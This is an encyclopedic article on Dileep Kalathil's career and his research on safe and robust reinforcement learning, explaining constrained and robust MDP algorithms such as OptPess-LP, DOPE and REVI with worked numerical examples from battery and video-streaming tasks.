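# Dileep Kalathil: career and research on safe and robust reinforcement learning

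## Career, collaborators and stated aims

Dileep Kalathil is an associate professor of electrical and computer engineering at Texas A&M University. He works on reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time in an unknown environment. He applies it to power grids, wireless networks and mobile robots. Since about 2019, much of his research has dealt with controllers that break safety limits and controllers that work in a simulator but not on the real system. In later papers, he applies related methods to language models.

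### How reinforcement learning works

RL researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. For a household battery controller, the state is the charge level and the current price of electricity, the actions are to charge, discharge or wait, and the reward is the money saved. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state.

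What makes the task hard is that a profitable action now can leave the system badly placed later. A battery that sells at a middling price is empty when the price peaks. The standard remedy, which the mathematician Richard Bellman worked out in the 1950s, gives every state a value: the total reward that the best policy would collect from there on. The Bellman update computes each state's value from the values of the states that may follow it:

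V(s) ← max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that discharging the battery earns $1 and leads to a state worth $10 with probability 0.9, and otherwise to a state worth nothing. If γ is 0.9, discharging is worth 1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 10), or $9.10. The update calculates the values of charging and waiting in the same way, then sets the current state's value to the highest of the three. Each sweep through all the states cuts the largest remaining error by at least a tenth, so the values converge. The best policy is then to take the highest-valued action in each state.

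All of this assumes known transition probabilities. Nobody knows them for a real grid or robot, so an RL algorithm has to rely on experience instead, which it gathers either on the real system or, far more often, in a simulator.

### From Calicut to Berkeley

According to his Texas A&M Engineering faculty profile, Kalathil received a bachelor's degree in electronics and communications engineering from the National Institute of Technology Calicut in 2006 and a master's in electrical engineering from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras in 2008. He completed a doctorate at the University of Southern California (USC) in 2014. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry for Dileep Manisser Kalathil lists Rahul Jain as his adviser and *Empirical Methods in Control and Optimization* as his dissertation. According to the speaker biography in a UC Irvine seminar notice, *Reinforcement Learning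 with Robustness and Safety Guarantees*, the dissertation won the electrical engineering department's prize for the best dissertation, and he had earlier won an award at Madras for the best academic performance in his department.

The dissertation's title shares the word "empirical" with *Empirical Dynamic Programming*, which William Haskell, Jain and Kalathil published in *Mathematics of Operations Research* in 2016. The method replaces the expectation over all possible next states in the Bellman update with an average over a small number of simulated ones. In the battery example, twenty draws might produce the $10 state seventeen times instead of the expected eighteen, and the update would then return $8.65 instead of $9.10. Each round uses new draws, so the error changes. The values therefore never settle, and the usual proof of convergence no longer works because it relies on repeating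 the same operation.

Haskell, Jain and Kalathil therefore worked with a weaker concept, a probabilistic fixed point. With enough samples in each update and enough rounds, the estimate lies within a chosen distance of the true values with a chosen probability, and the paper gives bounds on how many of each are enough. In every round, the discount factor shrinks the old error, while sampling adds new error. To show that the shrinking outweighs the added error most of the time, they compared the error with a simpler random process that usually steps down by one and occasionally jumps back to its highest level. This process is a pessimistic model of the error, so if it spends nearly all its time near the bottom, the real error must do so too. The theorem requires the simulated next states to follow the same probabilities as the real ones, a condition that matters for Kalathil's later work.

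Kalathil's other main result from USC concerns several learners acting at once. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a player chooses repeatedly among options ("arms") with unknown average payoffs, and must divide the rounds between trying arms and using the one that looks best. *Decentralized Learning for Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits*, by Kalathil, Naumaan Nayyar and Jain (2014), extends the problem to several players. An arm may be worth different amounts to different players, two players who pick the same arm both get nothing, and the players have no free channel over which to agree on who takes which arm. Radios searching for open frequencies face this situation.

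The authors measured success by regret, the total reward lost during learning compared with always using the best permitted policy, and added a penalty for any communication. In their algorithm, each player scores every arm by its average payoff so far plus a bonus for arms it has seldom tried. The players then divide the arms through a distributed auction, which they repeat at ever longer intervals to keep the communication penalty small. Regret grows only slightly faster than the square of the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round falls towards zero.

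Kalathil was a postdoctoral scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, from 2014 to 2017, where he worked with Kameshwar Poolla and Pravin Varaiya on the economics of electricity. The three wrote *Sharing Economy for Electricity Storage* with Chenye Wu, and *IEEE Transactions on Smart Grid* accepted it in 2017. The paper starts with a firm that pays more for power at peak hours than at night. The firm can charge a battery at night and use it to meet some of its peak demand. It gains by adding storage until the chance of needing the last unit equals that unit's cost divided by the gap between the two prices. If the gap is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and a unit of storage costs 4 cents a day, the firm buys enough to cover its peak needs on 60 per cent of days. On many of those days, part of the battery goes unused while some other firm runs short of storage.

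The paper models a market in which the firms can trade their stored energy. The price drops to the night rate when the firms together have energy to spare and rises to the peak rate when they do not. Each firm's best purchase of storage then depends on what the others buy, so the investment decision becomes a game. The authors proved that, under a condition on how each firm's demand moves with total demand, the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, a set of purchases from which no firm can gain by changing only its own purchase, and that these purchases minimise the firms' combined cost.

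These three papers contain theorems that give bounds for decisions under uncertainty, the kind of result Kalathil has continued to pursue. None of the papers limits what a learner may do while it learns.

### Texas A&M and the LENS Lab

Kalathil joined Texas A&M as an assistant professor in the autumn of 2017. Texas A&M Engineering's *Six new faculty members join the Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering* (2017) lists his research interests as statistical learning, stochastic control and game theory, with applications to transport, renewable energy and cyber-physical systems (machinery controlled by networked computers). The list does not include safety or robustness. In the same article, he said he wanted to mentor students in a way that gives them the confidence to explore their own ideas, and that he hoped to learn from them too.

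The Texas A&M University System (2024) put Kalathil forward for tenure effective 1 September 2024. His tenure summary lists 13 papers at leading machine learning conferences, 21 in journals and 32 at other conferences, and more than $2 million in research funding, of which his share exceeded $1.3 million. Some older university pages still call him an assistant professor, but Texas A&M University's catalogue page, *Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering*, lists him as an associate professor under the fuller name Dileep Manisseri Kalathil.

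Kalathil directs the Learning and Emerging Networked Systems Laboratory (LENS Lab) with Srinivas Shakkottai, a professor in the same department who works on communication networks and game theory. The lab's equipment includes software-defined radios, wheeled robots of several sizes and Amazon DeepRacers, which are self-driving toy cars. The group runs field experiments at a former air force base about ten miles from campus. Its sponsors include the National Science Foundation (NSF), Google, National Instruments and the US Army Futures Command. In September 2023 the lab announced two new grants, one for using reinforcement learning to control aircraft that take off and land vertically on ships, and the other for real-time control of cellular networks.

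The lab's wireless research includes *Structured Reinforcement Learning for Media Streaming at the Wireless Edge*, by Bura, Bobbili and colleagues, with both directors as co-authors. Its learned policies decide which users of a wireless network to favour from moment to moment so that their video plays well. Limited capacity is inherent to the task in such networks, since capacity given to one user is unavailable to others.

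Three of the lab's doctoral students graduated in August 2023. Kishan Panaganti, advised by Kalathil, wrote the dissertation "Robust Reinforcement Learning: Theory and Algorithms" and became a postdoctoral scholar at the California Institute of Technology. He is the first author of several of the robust RL papers. Archana Bura, advised by Shakkottai, Kalathil and Jean-Francois Chamberland, wrote "Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks" and then took a postdoctoral post at the University of California, San Diego. Bura is also the first author of the paper that introduced DOPE, an algorithm for exploring within a safety limit. Desik Rengarajan, advised jointly by Shakkottai and Kalathil, wrote "Enhancing Reinforcement Learning using Data and Structure" and then joined HP Labs as a research scientist. Sapana Chaudhary and Zaiyan Xu, who are also on the lab's student list from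 that period, became first authors of papers on training language models.

Two colleagues outside the lab have contributed to Kalathil's safety work. P. R. Kumar, a control theorist and member of the National Academy of Engineering, is a Regents Professor and Distinguished Professor, according to Texas A&M Engineering's *Computer Engineering & Systems*. Chao Tian, an information theorist, joined the department from the University of Tennessee the same semester Kalathil arrived. The three wrote the 2021 paper on OptPess, another method for learning under a safety limit, with Tao Liu and Ruida Zhou. Neither Liu nor Zhou is on the LENS Lab's lists of current and former students, and joint authorship does not show who supervised them.

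### The turn to safety and robustness

The earliest clear sign of the change is an NSF grant from a programme for early-career researchers, which funded Kalathil's project *Towards a Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Approach for Safe Operation of Distributed Energy Systems* from May 2019 to April 2021. Rooftop solar panels, electric vehicles and household batteries make power flows harder to predict, and one aim of the project was to keep the grid safe and reliable as that uncertainty grows.

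The project's worked example is the protective relay, a device that detects a fault on a power line and tells a circuit breaker to open. When a tree brings down a line, the nearest relay should act, so that few customers lose power. The next relay towards the substation should act only if the first one fails. The relays have to coordinate without exchanging messages. This is difficult to learn because each relay's neighbours are learning too, so the conditions it has adapted to keep changing.

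Kalathil got around this by using the shape of the network. The lines he considered branch outwards from the substation, and a relay's operation does not depend on the relays between it and the substation. The algorithm can therefore train the outermost relay first and work inwards one relay at a time, so that the behaviour of the relays further out has already settled when each one is trained. He called the method nested reinforcement learning. It suits networks of that shape but would not carry over directly to a grid with loops, where each relay's behaviour may depend on that of all the others.

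Work on general theory followed about two years later. The earliest papers that Kalathil cites as his group's work on robustness (Panaganti and colleagues) and safety (OptPess) both date from 2021. That year the NSF also gave him a CAREER award, its main grant for junior faculty, for a project titled "Towards a Principled Framework for Resilient, Data Efficient and Scalable Reinforcement Learning for ...", according to Texas A&M Engineering. This order suggests that his interest in safety grew out of power systems, where a bad decision can cut off a neighbourhood's electricity, and only later extended to RL in general.

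Kalathil's college made him a Holleran-Bowman Faculty Fellow in 2023. He is also a senior member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). He has served as an area chair, overseeing paper reviews, for the machine learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and AISTATS.

### What he has said about AI and safety

Kalathil made his most general public remarks on artificial intelligence in a talk to middle and high school students, reported in Texas A&M Engineering's *Kalathil discusses artificial intelligence at the Texas A&M Physics and Engineering Festival* (2019). He told them that the field's current goal is a machine that acts rationally, and that rationality depends on the decisions a machine makes, regardless of how it makes them. For example, a machine built to clean a room and one built to throw things around both act rationally, because each does what its designers set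 it to do. According to the article, he also said that researchers advise against trying to emulate the human brain, mostly because the brain is not modular in the way a computer is. The talk took place in an auditorium named after Stephen Hawking, and the article itself adds Hawking's warning that such technology could end mankind. Kalathil closed by saying that "we are living in a very, very exciting era."

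His statements on safety are narrower and concern engineering. When he received the CAREER award in 2021, Texas A&M Engineering described the project's aims as resilience, scalability and data efficiency. It illustrated resilience with a self-driving car that has learned to drive in Central Texas and then encounters unexpected snow. Kalathil called this an area of machine learning "that is not very well addressed". He also stressed the cost of collecting data from a drone, since somebody has to fly it and flights are expensive. Designers of learning algorithms must therefore often work with little data.

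By 2023, Kalathil was calling the central problem the simulation-to-reality gap, meaning the loss of performance when a policy trained in a simulator is used on a real system that behaves differently. Texas A&M Engineering presented it that year as one of the main obstacles to using RL in everyday life. Kalathil said that algorithms in general should have "a robustness and safety guarantee", and that the need is greater in RL because its algorithms control cars, power systems and communication networks. A guarantee in this field is a theorem stating that if the system meets certain assumptions, the learner's losses, or its breaches of a limit, stay below a given bound, often with a given probability. Its practical value depends on whether the real system meets those assumptions.

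Kalathil gives the fullest account of his aims in the slides for a talk at an NSF workshop on electricity and transport, *Machine Learning for Robust, Safe and Adaptive Cyber-Physical Energy System*, which cite papers up to 2023. He asked whether engineers could run an energy system with off-the-shelf machine learning algorithms, and his answer was discouraging. Most of reinforcement learning's successes, he wrote, came from games and simple robotic settings, and successes in real engineering systems were rare. OpenAI's celebrated robotic hand, which solved a Rubik's cube in 2019, had by his figure a success rate of only 32 per cent. He attributed the shortfall to a lack of guarantees of robustness, safety and adaptability, and warned that naive use of such algorithms "can lead to catastrophic failures".

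According to the slides, the simulation-to-reality gap arises because a simulator is only an approximation, the real system changes over time, and an adversary may disturb that system. In robotics, part mass, joint friction, sensor noise and command delay can all differ from their simulated values. Panaganti and Kalathil (2022), in the slides for *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, had already traced the problem to the usual assumption in RL research that a policy is tested in an environment identical to the one in which it was trained. Kalathil's empirical dynamic programming had rested on a similar assumption.

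In the workshop slides, robustness covers simulator errors, noisy or incomplete observations, and deliberate attacks. Adaptability means adjusting quickly to a changed environment, and Kalathil pairs it with the ability to scale to systems with many interacting parts. He also requires a safe algorithm to stay within its constraints "during learning and deployment". This is harder during learning, because an algorithm that learns by trial has to try actions whose results it does not know, and on a live grid some of those actions could cause the damage the constraints are meant to prevent.

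His judgement that real-world successes were rare reflects the time when he made it. RL has since become a standard stage in training large language models, including those that reason step by step, and so is used to build software that people use every day. His judgement may still hold for power grids and robots, the systems he was talking about, where trials cost more and an error can break equipment.

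In February 2024, Kalathil gave a talk at the University of Wisconsin that summarised his research programme in terms of "two fundamental sources of fragility", according to the abstract in SILO's *Reinforcement Learning with Robustness and Safety Guarantees*. One is the mismatch between the real system and the values used in training. The other is that any real controller has to meet safety criteria, which most RL algorithms built on neural networks overlook. The abstract defines safety as a set limit on how often the learned policy visits undesirable states and takes expensive actions. This definition does not forbid every bad event, and someone other than the algorithm has to decide which states count as undesirable and how many visits are too many.

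## Learning without breaking a safety limit

Kalathil's definition of safety has a standard mathematical form. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with a second quantity, a safety cost, whose expected total must stay below a set limit. The task is to find the policy π that solves

maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ τ

Here V_r(π) is the expected total reward over an episode of H steps, V_c(π) is the expected total safety cost over the same steps, and τ is the safety limit. Kalathil and his co-authors use this model to study safe exploration, which means trying unfamiliar actions to learn while staying within the limit.

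### Why ordinary exploration breaks the limit

In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) test their algorithm on a small video-streaming task. A base station sends packets to a device whose buffer holds up to 20. At each of ten steps, the station chooses either a fast service, which delivers a packet with probability 0.9, or a slow one, with probability 0.1. The video may stall when the buffer is empty, so the policy should keep packets in it. Each use of the fast service adds 1 to the safety cost, which has a limit of 5, so "safety" here means rationing the fast service, a shared resource. In a power system, the same kind of cost could count the moments when the grid's frequency leaves its permitted range.

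The Bellman update cannot solve this problem directly because it picks the best action in each state separately, while the limit applies to the total cost across all states. The best policy may also have to be random. If the limit were 4.5, the station might use the fast service four times and toss a coin to decide whether to use it a fifth time. When the transition probabilities are known, a linear program can find the best policy. Its unknowns are the probabilities of each combination of state, action and step. The streaming task has 21 × 2 × 10 = 420 such combinations. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these unknowns.

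An algorithm that does not know the transition probabilities has to explore, and the usual method is optimism. The algorithm assumes that an action it has rarely tried is as good as the data allow, tries it, and drops it if the results are poor. When applied to safety, the same rule makes an untested action look safe, so the algorithm learns that an action is dangerous by taking it.

Kalathil's group first asked how much data a constrained learner needs. HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Safety Constraints*, a paper with Kalathil and Shakkottai that appeared at the AAAI conference in 2021, calculated how many samples are enough to find a policy that comes within ε of the best reward and exceeds no limit by more than ε. If the algorithm can sample any action in any state at will, the number is

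(256 / ε²) × S²AH³ × log(12(N + 2)SAH / δ)

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, N the number of limits and δ the permitted chance of failure. Because N appears only inside the logarithm, extra limits cost little. In a problem the size of the streaming task, with δ at 5 per cent, going from one limit to a hundred raises the figure by 28 per cent. The number of states enters as a square because the authors, unable to use the Bellman update, had to bound the error for all policies at once.

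The paper states that "constraints are violated during the learning process" and aims to keep the violations few by learning quickly. It acknowledges that sampling every action in every state might itself be unsafe, and gives a second algorithm that learns from ordinary episodes, though this algorithm can also break the safety limits.

### OptPess-LP

Liu, Zhou and colleagues, including Kalathil, took up that problem in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021). The best earlier guarantees allowed both regret and total violation to grow with the square root of the number of episodes, so four times as many episodes could mean twice as much violation. The researchers considered this unacceptable for vehicles and power systems. In their introduction, they support the general point that many real applications impose strict safety constraints by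 citing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues that listed safe exploration as an open problem.

Their first algorithm, OptPess-LP, needs a baseline, a policy already known to be safe, with an expected cost c₀ strictly below the limit. The baseline may earn very little reward. Each episode then goes as follows:

1. The algorithm estimates the rewards, costs and transition probabilities from all earlier episodes. For each action in each state it also computes an uncertainty β = √(Z/n), where n is the number of past trials at that step and Z is a logarithmic factor.
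2. It adds (1 + HS)β to each estimated safety cost, which is the pessimistic part, and a larger multiple of β to each estimated reward, which is the optimistic part.
3. It recalculates the baseline's expected cost with the inflated figures. If the result is at least halfway from c₀ to τ, the data are still too thin, and the baseline runs for the whole episode.
4. Otherwise, a linear program finds the policy with the highest inflated reward among those whose inflated cost is within the limit, and that policy runs instead.

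The inflation in step 2 is large enough to cover errors in the estimated transition probabilities as well as in the costs. With high probability, any policy that passes the inflated test is therefore safe on the real system.

The drawback is that the test may also exclude the best policy. To limit the damage, the proof considers a mixture that follows the best policy in some episodes and the baseline in the rest, with just enough of the baseline to pass the test. The mixture earns less than the best policy, and the loss is greater when the margin τ − c₀ is small, because a baseline close to the limit offsets little of the extra cost. The authors made the reward bonus large enough to cover this loss, which is why the margin appears in the regret bound:

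regret ≤ order of H³/(τ − c₀) × √(S³AK)

This bound omits logarithms and terms that do not grow with K. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds and every episode's policy meets the safety limit. The average loss per episode shrinks towards zero as K grows, so the algorithm eventually performs almost as well as the best safe policy.

### DOPE

The OptPess paper contained no experiments. When Bura and colleagues implemented OptPess-LP, they found its performance "singularly bad" because it often returned to the baseline for long stretches. This is unsurprising, given how much the algorithm inflates costs. In the streaming task, the multiplier 1 + HS is 211. After 10,000 trials of an action in a given state and step, β is still above 0.01, so the algorithm adds more than 2 to a cost that can never exceed 1.

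DOPE, short for Doubly Optimistic and Pessimistic Exploration, keeps the inflated costs and the reward bonus but adds optimism about the transition model. It maintains a set of all transition probabilities consistent with the data, and its linear program chooses a model from that set together with a policy. If the data are consistent with the fast service working either 85 or 95 per cent of the time, the program can plan with whichever figure gives the higher reward. A policy that is safe in the chosen model could still be unsafe in reality, so DOPE inflates costs enough to cover the largest difference in cost that switching to the real model could make.

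DOPE's regret bound is of order H³/(τ − c₀) × S√(AK). This is smaller than OptPess-LP's bound by a factor of the square root of the number of states, which is about 4.6 in the streaming task. Bura and colleagues attribute the improvement to double optimism. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute it to a tighter inflation of the costs, and the formulas support their explanation. OptPess-LP allows the same error for each of the 21 possible next buffer levels, although the buffer can only rise by one, fall by one or stay the same. DOPE scales the allowance to how variable each transition is, so the 18 impossible levels add only a small term that shrinks quickly.

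DOPE also has to begin with the baseline, because at first no policy passes the inflated test. The length of this phase is of order S²AH⁴/(τ − c₀)². In the streaming task the baseline's expected cost is 1, a fifth of the limit, so the margin τ − c₀ is 4 and the expression equals 441 × 2 × 10,000 / 16, or 551,250. This figure leaves out constants and logarithms, so it is not an estimate of how many episodes the phase will last. A baseline with an expected cost of 3 would halve the margin and quadruple the figure to 2,205,000. The paper's appendix puts the baseline's cost at a tenth of the limit, which would give about 436,000. The equivalent expression for OptPess-LP comes to about 46 million.

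The authors averaged their results over 20 runs of each task. Besides streaming, they used a "factored" task, in which the safety-relevant features can be separated from the rest. It has three states in a circle, where staying put incurs costs and moving on does not. An appendix adds a third task, in which a shop restocks its shelves each day. DOPE and OptPess-LP never broke the limit in any task. DOPE's regret grew linearly during the baseline phase and then flattened as the theory predicts, while OptPess-LP was still losing reward at a nearly constant rate. OptCMDP, an optimistic algorithm without the pessimistic part, had the lowest regret in the streaming task but heavily violated the limit. Less cautious baselines reduced DOPE's regret slightly.

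The comparison is fair in that both safe algorithms started from the same baseline and used the uncertainty formulas from their own papers. But practitioners often scale down the values these formulas produce, and the experiments do not show how OptPess-LP would perform with smaller values.

### Learning without a known safe policy

Liu and colleagues designed a second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, for cases where engineers know that a safe policy exists and know its safety cost, but do not have the policy itself. The algorithm multiplies safety cost by a penalty weight and looks for the policy with the highest reward after subtracting this penalty. After each episode, the weight rises if the estimated safety cost was above a tightened limit, τ − ε, and falls if it was below. The tightening ε shrinks as learning proceeds. A modified Bellman update can find each policy, so the algorithm does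 not need a linear program.

The regret bound has the same order as that of OptPess-LP, but the algorithm may break the limit. With high probability, its total violation stays below a constant however many episodes it runs, though that constant can be very large. In the streaming task, the paper's formula keeps ε above the limit of 5 for more than a billion episodes. No policy could meet the tightened limit during those episodes, so the proof has to allow for violations in all of them.

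The way the paper counts violations also weakens the guarantee. The two measures differ in where they cut off negative values:

OptPess-PrimalDual: max{0, Σ (V_c(π_k) − τ)}

DOPE: Σ max{0, V_c(π_k) − τ}

Suppose the limit is 5 and the policies alternate between expected costs of 8 and 2. Under the first measure, the differences of +3 and −3 cancel, so the total violation after 1,000 episodes is zero. The second measure counts only the 500 unsafe episodes, at 3 each, for a total of 1,500. The total on the first measure can therefore stay bounded even if the policies break the limit in every other episode indefinitely.

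Methods that adjust a penalty for breaking the limit do tend to swing back and forth in this way. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) pointed out that the existing guarantees for such methods, including those of Liu and colleagues, let errors cancel out. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024), Müller, Alatur and colleagues observed the swings in simulation. On a random task with five states, a standard algorithm of this kind kept breaking the limit for as long as it ran. Their own version discourages large penalties and rewards varied behaviour, which damps the swings. They did not test OptPess-PrimalDual, so it may perform better in practice than its guarantee.

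Müller and colleagues proved that their algorithm's total violation over K episodes grows no faster than K^0.93, even when safe episodes are not allowed to offset unsafe ones. The share of seriously unsafe episodes therefore falls to zero, but very slowly. On this bound, halving the average violation takes more than ten thousand times as many episodes. Later the same year, *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) lowered the growth to the square root of K, the best possible order for regret.

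Neither result guarantees safety in every episode, and Müller and colleagues explain that no algorithm could do so without further assumptions, since an untried action may be unsafe. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents an algorithm that may break limits while it searches for a safe policy, but with high probability breaks none afterwards. The total violation stays below a constant even though safe episodes don't offset violations in other episodes, which makes this a stronger form of the guarantee for OptPess-PrimalDual.

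### What a safe episode can contain

Even OptPess-LP and DOPE guarantee less than the phrase "zero violation" suggests. Their theorems hold only with high probability, but this is a minor qualification because the bounds depend logarithmically on the failure probability δ, so engineers can make it very small. The theorems also require the transition probabilities to stay the same across episodes.

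The more serious qualification is that the limit applies to expected cost. In the streaming task, a policy that uses the fast service ten times in half of all episodes and never in the rest has an expected cost of 5, so it counts as safe in every episode. S-OPS, an algorithm that Zuo and Stradi (2026) analyse and improve in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, relies on this. Suppose the limit is 5, the baseline costs 1, and the policy to be tried has an expected cost that could be as high as 8. Before the episode, S-OPS chooses at random between the baseline, with probability 3/7, and the risky policy, with probability 4/7. The expected cost is then at most 5, so the episode counts as safe even when the risky policy is chosen.

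A limit on expected cost is reasonable for a radio budget, since heavy use in one episode and light use in the next may do no harm, but it is poorly suited to preventing collisions. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, object that expected costs spread the danger of a single state over the whole trajectory, whereas a car has to keep its distance at every moment. They describe an algorithm similar to DOPE and conclude that such methods do not ensure absolute safety.

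Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish seven common kinds of safety limit and place DOPE with those on expected total cost. Stricter kinds require the total cost to stay within the limit in every possible episode, or the cost at each step to stay within a limit. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) uses a version of the per-step limit in which an action is safe only if its own cost is acceptable and every state it can lead to is also safe.

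Limits on each step can also be too strict. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone that can briefly use a lot of power but must not drain its battery. A limit on each step would forbid the harmless peak. The example supports limiting the total over an episode, but not averaging over episodes, because a drone whose average power use is within the limit could still drain its battery and crash on one flight in ten.

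### Narrow margins and large systems

Yu and colleagues later tightened DOPE's bounds. Their algorithm, DOPE+, reduces the cost inflation further by using the variance of future costs instead of their largest possible value. This lowers the regret bound by a factor of the square root of the episode length, which is about 3.2 in the streaming task. When the margin is a fixed share of the episode length, the bound is within a factor of √S of the theoretical minimum. The researchers also found a minor flaw in DOPE's proof, which requires that the inflation never grow as data accumulate. The published formula can occasionally let it grow, but a slightly larger term fixes the proof.

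All these bounds get worse as the baseline's margin shrinks. Zuo and Stradi showed that an algorithm can avoid much of this effect by first looking for a better baseline. Their algorithm stays within the limit while it searches for a policy with at least half the largest margin any policy could have, then uses that policy as the new baseline. In the streaming task the largest margin is 5, because the station could never use the fast service. If the original baseline had a margin of 0.5, the main term of the regret bound would depend on 5 instead of 0.5, though the original margin would still affect how long the search takes. They also proved that no safe algorithm can do better by more than logarithmic factors when rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes.

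Large state spaces are a harder obstacle. OptPess-LP and DOPE keep separate statistics for every state, which Bura and colleagues named as the main limitation of their work. A robot arm with seven joints, each measured to only 100 positions, already has 100 trillion states. Kitamura and colleagues achieved safety in every episode with an amount of computation that does not depend on the number of states. However, they assumed that rewards, costs and transitions are linear functions of a known set of features, and few real machines come with such a set.

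Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, cite DOPE among methods that have strong guarantees but do not scale well to continuous problems. Their algorithm samples plausible models of the machine and accepts only policies that stay within the limit in all of them. It worked in simulation and on real robots. The theorem can require a very large number of models, but they found that far fewer were enough in practice, so the working version relies partly on experience rather than proof.

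Their method, too, requires prior knowledge, in the form of an initial model with a known bound on its error and at least one policy that is safe for every machine within that bound. Power companies and factories often have a cautious controller that could serve as this policy. Where none exists, Vignola and colleagues suggest deriving the model and the policy from recorded data or a simulator. A simulator helps only if engineers can say how far it may differ from the real machine.

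## Learning from a simulator that differs from the real system

Robust reinforcement learning starts from a statement of how far the simulator may be wrong. Engineers specify an uncertainty set, a collection of transition models that contains the simulator's own model and the others that the real system might follow. A robust MDP is an MDP with such a set in place of a single transition model. The task is to find the policy π that solves

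maximise over π of [ min over P in U of V(π, P) ]

Here U is the uncertainty set and V(π, P) is the expected total reward of policy π under model P. If the real system is in the set, the policy's expected total reward on that system is at least this worst-case value.

### The worst model in the set

The robust Bellman update replaces the average value of the next state with the lowest average that any model in the set allows:

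V(s) ← max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) ]

In the earlier battery example, discharging led to a state worth $10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise to a worthless one, for an average of $9. If an adversary can shift up to 0.1 of probability between these outcomes, the worst shift changes the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, so the robust value is $8. The value of discharging then falls from $9.10 to 1 + 0.9 × 8, or $8.20.

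This caution can change the decision. Suppose waiting earns nothing now but leads to a state worth $9.50, an outcome the adversary cannot alter. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 9.50, or $8.55, so an ordinary learner discharges and a robust learner waits. The robust learner earns 55 cents less than the ordinary one if the simulator was accurate, and 35 cents more if the adversary's probabilities were the true ones.

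The update needs a separate set U(s, a) for each state and action, a property called rectangularity. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives an example of what can go wrong without it. The learner keeps returning to a state with two actions, and there are two possible models. In one, the first action always leads to a good state and the second to a bad one, and in the other the reverse is true. A policy that ignores the past can do no better than toss a coin each time, while a policy with memory can toss a coin once, see which action works and stick to it. The best policy may therefore depend on the whole history, but the Bellman update gives each state a single value. For some sets, even calculating the worst-case return of a fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

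With a rectangular set, the adversary chooses the worst probabilities for each state and action independently, and the update converges much as the ordinary one does. The independent choices make the robust value more pessimistic. In the two-action example, the adversary can send both actions to the bad state, so the robust value is zero even though one of the two actions works under each model. Similarly, a real robot has one mass, but a rectangular set allows it to be heavy in one position and light in the next.

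### Learning from simulator samples

Early methods for robust MDPs assumed that the designer knew the simulator's transition probabilities. Panaganti and Kalathil asked how much data a learner needs if it can only run the simulator. Their algorithm, robust empirical value iteration (REVI), has four steps:

1. It runs the simulator N times for every action in every state and records the next states.
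2. It takes the observed frequencies as estimates of the transition probabilities.
3. It builds an uncertainty set around these estimates, with a radius c that the designer chooses.
4. It repeats the robust Bellman update until the values settle.

Like Kalathil's earlier empirical dynamic programming, REVI uses samples in place of unknown probabilities. But it draws them only once, so the values converge. Its uncertainty set also allows for differences between the simulator and the real system.

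Sampling errors are harder to control here than in ordinary RL because the minimum over an estimated set is generally biased, unlike an average over sampled next states. Panaganti and Kalathil therefore bounded the error for all possible value functions at once, which added a factor of S, the number of states, to the amount of data required.

They analysed three ways of measuring the distance between two sets of probabilities. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes. Chi-square divides each squared change by the simulator's probability and sums the results. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old. The table gives each distance for the shift from 0.9 to 0.8, and the order of the total number of samples that is enough to come within ε of the best robust value, where A is the number of actions.

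| Distance | Shift from 0.9 to 0.8 | Samples, without logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.10 | S²A / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) |
| Chi-square | 0.11 | c × S²A / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) |
| KL | 0.044 | exp(1/(1 − γ)) / c² × S²A / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) |
| None (ordinary RL) | – | SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) |

For a problem with 64 states and a discount factor γ of 0.9, the total variation bound on the number of samples is 640 times the bound for ordinary, non-robust reinforcement learning. The KL bound contains an exponential factor, which is about 22,000 at the same γ and more than 10⁴³ when γ is 0.99.

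The choice of distance also determines which changes the adversary can make. Under total variation, it can move probability to states that the simulator never produces from the current one. Under the other two measures, such a move has infinite distance, so it is ruled out whatever the radius. In the battery example, a chi-square adversary cannot change the outcome of waiting, because that outcome is certain in the simulator. A total variation adversary could send the battery to a worthless state with probability 0.1. This would cut the value of waiting to about $7.70, and the robust learner would discharge instead of waiting.

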